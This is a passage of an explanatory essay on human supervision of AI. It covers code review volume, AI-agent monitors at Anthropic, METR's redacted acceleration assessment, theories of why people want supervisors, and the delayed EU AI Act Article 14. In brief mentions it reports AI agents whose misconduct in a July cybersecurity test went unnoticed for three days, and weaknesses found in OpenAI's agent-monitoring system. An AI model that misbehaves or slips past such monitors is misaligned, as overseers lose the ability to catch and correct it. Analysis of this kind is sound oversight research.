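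This evidence supports the second step better than the others. Taking shortcuts is different from losing a skill, and a study of essay writing is weak evidence about whether an engineer with 20 years' experience can still find a fault. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility. But some of Anthropic's staff describe something like the third step. One told the company they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

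Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the tool and the workplace. A tool could make reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, or group related actions so that people can judge them together. Employers could rotate staff, have them regularly work without AI, and stop rewarding them for the volume they approve. They could also plant known errors in the AI's output and check whether reviewers catch them. This would directly measure whether an organisation's review works, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

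They answer three objections. People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, but a search engine only returns pages to judge, while an agent takes actions. Better explanations may help, but tired people do not read them closely. AI may become reliable enough to need no oversight, but they say nobody has demonstrated this. The last reply is the weakest, because oversight can stop being worthwhile long before an AI is perfect, as the arithmetic of review showed. Their remedies also do not reduce the volume of code to review. An engineer who records an opinion before each review may read more carefully, but will read fewer than 2,000 lines a day.

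### Projects that refuse AI contributions

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they face the same growth in volume without an employer to pay for reviewers. Ronacher reports that one popular project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 proposed changes. At 20 a day, maintainers would need four months to clear them, even if nobody sent any more.

Some software projects have banned AI-written code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024, citing uncertain copyright, poor quality and ethical objections to the AI industry. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, followed in 2025 because its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the maintainers doubted that anyone could certify this for a language model's output. The Linux kernel project uses the same certificate but accepts AI-assisted code as long as a person signs the certificate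 and takes responsibility for the code.

LLVM, which makes tools for building programming languages, allows AI but requires contributors to read and understand its output before asking anyone else to review it. This makes the person who saved time by using AI do the first review. For similar reasons, the file-transfer project curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. It had paid for them since 2019, but false reports written with AI were exhausting its small team.

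Some reasons for banning AI-written code will last longer than others. Complaints about quality weaken as the models improve, and Gentoo's council left room to reconsider its ban if a tool addressed its concerns. But better code does not settle who owns it, and maintainers still need time to review good contributions. A ban is difficult to enforce because maintainers often cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote a change. It may still be useful because it lets volunteers reject obviously AI-written changes in seconds without proving that the code is bad.

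### An outside assessment and its redactions

Anthropic could not adopt such a ban without giving up most of its output. Instead, it has let outsiders examine how it works. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews, saw internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

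METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The main evidence it could publish was a combined benchmark score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

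METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which limits what readers can check. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable motive, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, but readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a method or spares the company embarrassment. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

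The assessment was still worth having, because nobody outside Anthropic could have known how much uncertainty its public risk report left out without access to the private version as well. The public report, released in August, had put the acceleration from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its amended share filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had now met its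 threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

METR measured speed, however, and did not examine whether anyone had properly checked the code. Another exercise came closer to doing so. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

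In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. More evaluators would not help the public much if the company could still redact whatever it liked. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress should demand the full report. A government body that could read the evidence in confidence could at least judge the redactions without revealing the methods to competitors.

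### When one AI reviews another

At Anthropic, a team of Claude agents now reads nearly every proposed code change. The agents look for bugs, try to rule out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced them. A person still has to approve each change. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line edit that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer later said they would have missed the problem.

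Anthropic found that this kind of review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement, but Claude would have missed the other two thirds as well. The company also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. This is weaker evidence, because an engineer in a hurry may accept a finding without checking it.

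Whether AI review of AI-written code counts as supervision depends partly on whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the writer. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI reviewer finds 60. A second reviewer that has the same success rate but misses flaws independently of the first would find 24 of the remaining 40, leaving 16. A second copy of the first reviewer might find hardly any. Using a model from another company should help, though models trained on similar data may share some weaknesses.

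How much an engineer has to trust an AI reviewer also depends on what it reports. If it reports that a program crashes when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, the engineer can check by entering such a name. But when it reports finding nothing wrong, the engineer has no specific claim to test and has to trust the AI. Formal verification avoids this problem because a simple, well-understood program does the checking, but it can only show that code meets its specification, and most software has no exact specification.

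With AI review, people therefore still have to check the reviewer, but that can be a smaller task than checking the code. Instead of reading 10,000 lines a day, they can estimate how often the reviewer misses something by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for human reviewers. If it found 45 out of 50 planted errors, its true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 78% and 97%. The real errors might be harder to find than the planted ones, so people would have to keep adding examples from actual failures.

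Anthropic similarly relies on AI to monitor its agents. ITHome reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. A second monitor flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Staff could check the ranking by also reading a random sample of the others. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, the true rate of serious cases among the others could still be as high as 1%, or about 1,000 a week.

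## Why a capable system without supervision is treated as a threat

The German managers surveyed by Rost and Stephany wanted a person to review an AI's work, even for data maintenance. The American Medical Association wants a doctor to direct every AI tool used in treatment. Accuracy alone cannot explain these demands, because a reviewer can make a good system less accurate. Supervision might keep people attentive, make someone answerable for harm, limit errors that would otherwise occur everywhere at once, guard against behaviour that no test has revealed, or protect a profession's work. These explanations can all be partly true, but each implies a different condition under which a supervisor would be unnecessary.

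### Keeping people attentive

An employee has less reason to think hard about a decision if a machine will usually make it anyway. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of this idea. An organisation must choose among several options, such as job applicants, without knowing which is best. An AI finds the best one with a fixed probability. An employee can also investigate, and is more likely to succeed with more effort. But the employee's favourite option is slightly worse for the organisation than the best one, perhaps because a hiring manager prefers applicants from their old university.

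If the employee has the final say, they choose their favourite when they have found it and otherwise follow the AI. If the AI has the final say, the employee's findings count only when the AI has found nothing. Let *E* be the AI's chance of success, *e* the employee's, and *a* the value to the organisation of the employee's favourite, where the best option is worth 1. The average value to the organisation is then:

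- employee in charge: *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *E*
- AI in charge: *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *a*

Suppose the AI succeeds 70% of the time and the employee's favourite option is worth 0.95 to the organisation. The employee values the organisation's best option at 0.6 and their own favourite at 1. They would succeed 80% of the time without an AI, and their success rate is proportional to what they gain by investigating. If they are in charge, relying on the AI would give them an average of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so they gain 0.58 by investigating and succeed 46.4% of the time. If the AI is in charge, investigating benefits them only in the 30% of cases where the AI fails, so they succeed 24% of the time.

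| Arrangement | Employee's success rate | AI's success rate | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee without AI | 80% | – | 0.760 |
| AI in charge | 24% | 70% | 0.768 |
| Employee in charge | 46.4% | 70% | 0.816 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an organisation may put an employee in charge even when the AI is more accurate. The employee makes more effort, and the organisation can still fall back on the AI. Susan Athey told Miller (2020) that a firm might "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention", even if the AI makes better decisions.

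The result depends on how closely the employee's interests match the organisation's. If the employee's favourite were worth only 0.8, the AI should be in charge (0.758 against 0.746). The same is true whenever the AI's success rate is at least as high as the value of the employee's favourite (95% in the original example). Below that level, a better AI can leave the organisation worse off because the employee stops trying. Athey and colleagues show that a firm might then prefer a less reliable AI, or an "antagonistic" one whose suggestions the employee dislikes enough to make an effort to avoid them.

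All this assumes that authority makes people try harder, but there is little direct evidence that it does when they work with AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on AI in the workplace, found only nine pieces of direct evidence on how organisations divide authority between workers and AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses another model to show that people with the final say may still accept an answer from an AI that is less accurate than they are, because the improvement from working out their own answer isn't worth the extra effort. It proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions.

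Having the final say may also give managers little control. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI that lists options and describes their advantages. Such a system can gain real authority even while managers approve every decision. In any case, Athey's model describes what is good for an employer, so it cannot explain why patients or the public would want a supervisor.

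### Somebody to answer for harm

An AI system cannot lose a licence or pay compensation. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that if people give up control completely, nobody is clearly responsible for what the system does, and public trust suffers. A named supervisor seems to solve this problem.

But the supervisor may be the wrong person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for people who take the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas these people protect the technology's reputation.

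One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to take over. One of them raised the nose, although pilots need to lower it to recover from a stall. The plane tilted so steeply that the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated planes, where pilots mainly monitor the controls.

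American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, but objects that pilots remained legally responsible for the whole flight after automation had taken over most of it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had not braked in time. But investigators also found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving.

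The blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine or its maker. The operators could not have known anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. The examples show that people can blame the wrong person, but not how common moral crumple zones are, because Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied public blame more than legal liability.

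If people want a supervisor mainly so that somebody will answer for harm, they should be willing to do without one when a company accepts full liability and can afford to pay. A survey could test this by describing the same autonomous system with and without that liability cover. If the cover didn't affect whether respondents wanted a supervisor, they would probably have another reason for wanting one.

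### Errors that strike everywhere at once

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same type of illness and each sees a different doctor. If every doctor has a 5% chance of error, independently of the others, about 50 patients will get a wrong diagnosis. The number will nearly always be between 36 and 64.

Now suppose all 1,000 patients use the same AI model, which is always right about 98% of illnesses and always wrong about the other 2%. It makes 20 errors per illness on average, fewer than half as many as the doctors, but it misdiagnoses either none of the patients with a given illness or all 1,000. Across 100 illnesses with 1,000 patients each, the doctors would make about 5,000 errors, spread over all the illnesses. The AI would make about 2,000, all in perhaps two illnesses.

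Second opinions are also less useful when both come from the same model. If two doctors are each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, so comparing their answers would expose most errors. A second copy of the AI would repeat the first one's mistakes, so the error rate would stay at 2%. Patients who can get a second opinion might therefore be safer with the less accurate doctors, provided somebody can settle disagreements.

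Engineers call a similar problem common-mode failure. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, had at least two of every safety system. But Elish explains that emergency water pipes were useless because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed.

In reality, doctors' errors are not independent, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. A model's concentrated errors can also be easier to find. In the example, 100 checks, one for each illness, would reveal both of the AI's failures, though real failures may affect groups that nobody thought to check separately. The danger of correlated error is therefore a good reason to test the AI on many kinds of case or compare it with a differently built system, but a weaker reason to have a person approve every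 diagnosis. If hospitals used several differently built models and people still demanded that approval, correlated error could not be their main concern.

### Behaviour outside the test

A test score measures performance on cases like those in the test. Elish notes that designers cannot anticipate every "edge case", or unusual combination of circumstances, and that most accidents are edge cases. Aviation authorities certify an autopilot to work only under certain conditions. It counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over when those conditions end. The pilot must therefore handle the situations the designers could not plan for.

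Human experts also have unknown limits, but people have centuries of experience with how doctors fail and far less with how AI systems fail. Even the AI testing experts at the UK's AI Security Institute did not foresee how the agents would behave in July's cybersecurity test.

An example from mathematics suggests that concern about failure in untested cases matters. Once Lean has checked a proof, no untested case remains in which the proof might fail. Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without asking for a person to approve each step.

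In fields without formal verification, a long record of good results in varied conditions should gradually make people less worried. If it does not, fear of the unknown is a poor explanation for their demands for supervision. A good record may also make a supervisor less useful. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research in which people who trusted an automated system more were less likely to detect its failures, and concludes that more capable systems are harder to supervise. People may therefore have good reason to want a supervisor for a system with unknown limits, even when the supervisor is unlikely to notice a failure.

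### Protecting a profession's work

If the law requires a doctor to supervise every diagnostic system, doctors keep their income and their authority over diagnosis. In Andrew Abbott's terms, they keep their professional jurisdiction. Self-interest would explain why a profession insists that the supervisor be one of its members, and why it asks for proof that AI is safe but seldom for proof that its members' review helps. The American Medical Association's framework fits this pattern.

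However, many people who want supervision have no such interest. The German managers could have saved money by dropping human review. The volunteers who run the LLVM software project earn nothing from their rule that contributors must check AI-written code themselves. Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. A medical association could show that self-interest was not its main reason for wanting supervision by accepting supervisors from outside the profession wherever they catch more errors than doctors do.

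### Rules that people cannot carry out

Lawmakers often require human supervision, whatever the reason for wanting it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such laws, guidelines and related documents from around the world. (This is Ben Green of the University of Michigan, not the mathematician who wrote about the Royal Society letter.) Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement.

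Green argues that people generally cannot provide the protection these policies promise. An agency can get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve everything. Human discretion may also make decisions worse. In London, police officers thought a live facial recognition system was right three times as often as it actually was. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" involvement. Several recommend explaining the algorithm to its overseers, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

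Green's second objection is that these policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but it allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score has no purpose if it cannot affect the sentence, and that the court's concerns remain if it can.

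Human oversight can also protect those who chose the system from blame. After facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although the same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective became a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails, even though the chief and the suppliers were responsible for putting the system into use.

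Green would make an agency justify its choice of algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the system. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use without frequent corrections, the agency should improve it or give it up. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

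Many of Green's examples involve algorithms with high error rates, but the newest diagnostic systems outperform doctors on some tasks. With these systems, the greater danger is that supervisors will introduce errors, not that they will miss them. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works makes sense for both kinds of system.

### What effective oversight requires

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. Their framework sets three conditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening. The examples in the table, which are not from their framework, show what happens when each condition is missing.

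| Condition | What the overseer needs | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | The relevant facts, in time to act | Operators at Three Mile Island had no direct reading of the cooling water level |
| Detection | To notice those facts | Nobody was watching for the AI agents' misconduct in July, which went unnoticed for three days |
| Interpretation | To understand what the facts mean | Radiologists misjudged what an AI's prediction added to their own reading |
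| Capability | Authority, skill and willingness to act | German loan consultants could not easily overrule the AI |
| Feasibility | An intervention that is practical in the circumstances | An engineer with 10,000 new lines of code a day has time to read 2,000 |

An overseer generally needs all five conditions. If each held independently in 80% of the cases where something goes wrong, all five would hold in only about 33% of those cases (0.8⁵). An organisation that improves its training but leaves reviewers without enough time may therefore gain very little.

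What counts as success also depends on the goal. The simplest goal is for a person to take over when the AI reaches its limits. A harder one is for the person to recognise when the AI's answer is wrong. The most ambitious is for the person and the AI together to do better than either alone, which requires the person to recognise wrong answers and leave correct ones unchanged.

Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each could leave it to the other. The framework can therefore help an organisation spot gaps, but nobody has yet shown that using it reduces harm. They also concede that overseeing every action as it happens may be impossible when many AI agents work together, and suggest building limits into such systems before deployment.

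### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
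- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The article requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, its independence and how it is used, so a system may generally act without a person approving every output if people can monitor and stop it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

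Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider designs the system. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles address most of the conditions in Gaube and colleagues' framework, at least on paper.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The new dates depend on the type of system:

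| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education, credit assessment and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The examples come from the National Law Review. Some products may eventually face lighter duties, because the Commission must still specify which requirements it may limit for systems in the second group (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

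Even then, enforcement will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for "effective" oversight or for how well somebody must understand a system's limits. Making people aware of automation bias may also achieve little. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine's answers. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to employers, would give a regulator better evidence.

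### Where future supervisors will come from

Both the law and the framework assume that organisations can find people with enough expertise to supervise AI. In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) argues that such people may become scarce because professionals develop their expertise through the junior work that AI now does. Anyone can learn to spot an answer that is badly formatted or contradicts itself, but recognising a plausible answer that is wrong takes years of experience in the field. Using AI well therefore depends on expertise that its use may prevent people from acquiring, a dependence Lovett calls the "Validation Tether".

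Each employer has a reason to leave the training of juniors to others. As an invented example, suppose a profession has 100 firms, and each saves €50,000 by not training one junior. Each missing expert later costs the profession €200,000, split equally among the firms. If only one firm skips the training, it saves €50,000 and bears €2,000 of the cost. If all 100 firms skip it, each saves €50,000 but loses €200,000. Before AI, firms trained juniors largely because they needed somebody to do the junior work, so the profession kept producing new experts without anyone planning it.

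The shortage would take years to appear. Lovett reasons that today's experienced staff began their careers between about 2003 and 2020. If firms stopped hiring beginners in 2023, employers would notice the shortage only between 2030 and 2045. Until then, existing experts would keep catching errors, and the decision to stop training beginners would seem sensible.

Some evidence fits this account. Lovett cites American payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. In a separate experiment, people did better at a task with AI help but kept no advantage when they later worked without it. A profession could therefore keep hiring beginners and still produce fewer experts.

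There is also evidence to the contrary. A Danish study found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours during the first two years of generative AI, and some ways of working with AI have improved doctors' diagnoses. Most of the German managers surveyed by Rost and Stephany expected no change in entry-level hiring. Lovett says that a profession-wide shortage of expertise is a prediction and has not yet been observed.

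Professions differ in how well they could prevent a decline in training. Doctors must complete supervised practice before they can work independently, so hospitals cannot simply stop training them. Lovett considers software engineering, financial analysis and legal research more vulnerable, partly because AI can do much of their junior work and they have fewer such rules. In those fields, employers would have to agree to share the cost of training, or a professional body or government would have to make them.

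Lovett's argument also assumes that AI will continue to need human supervision. If AI stops needing supervisors before the shortage arrives, losing them will matter much less. But firms are already deciding whether to hire juniors, before anyone knows whether that will happen. If a profession stops hiring them and supervisors are still needed, training replacements would take many years.
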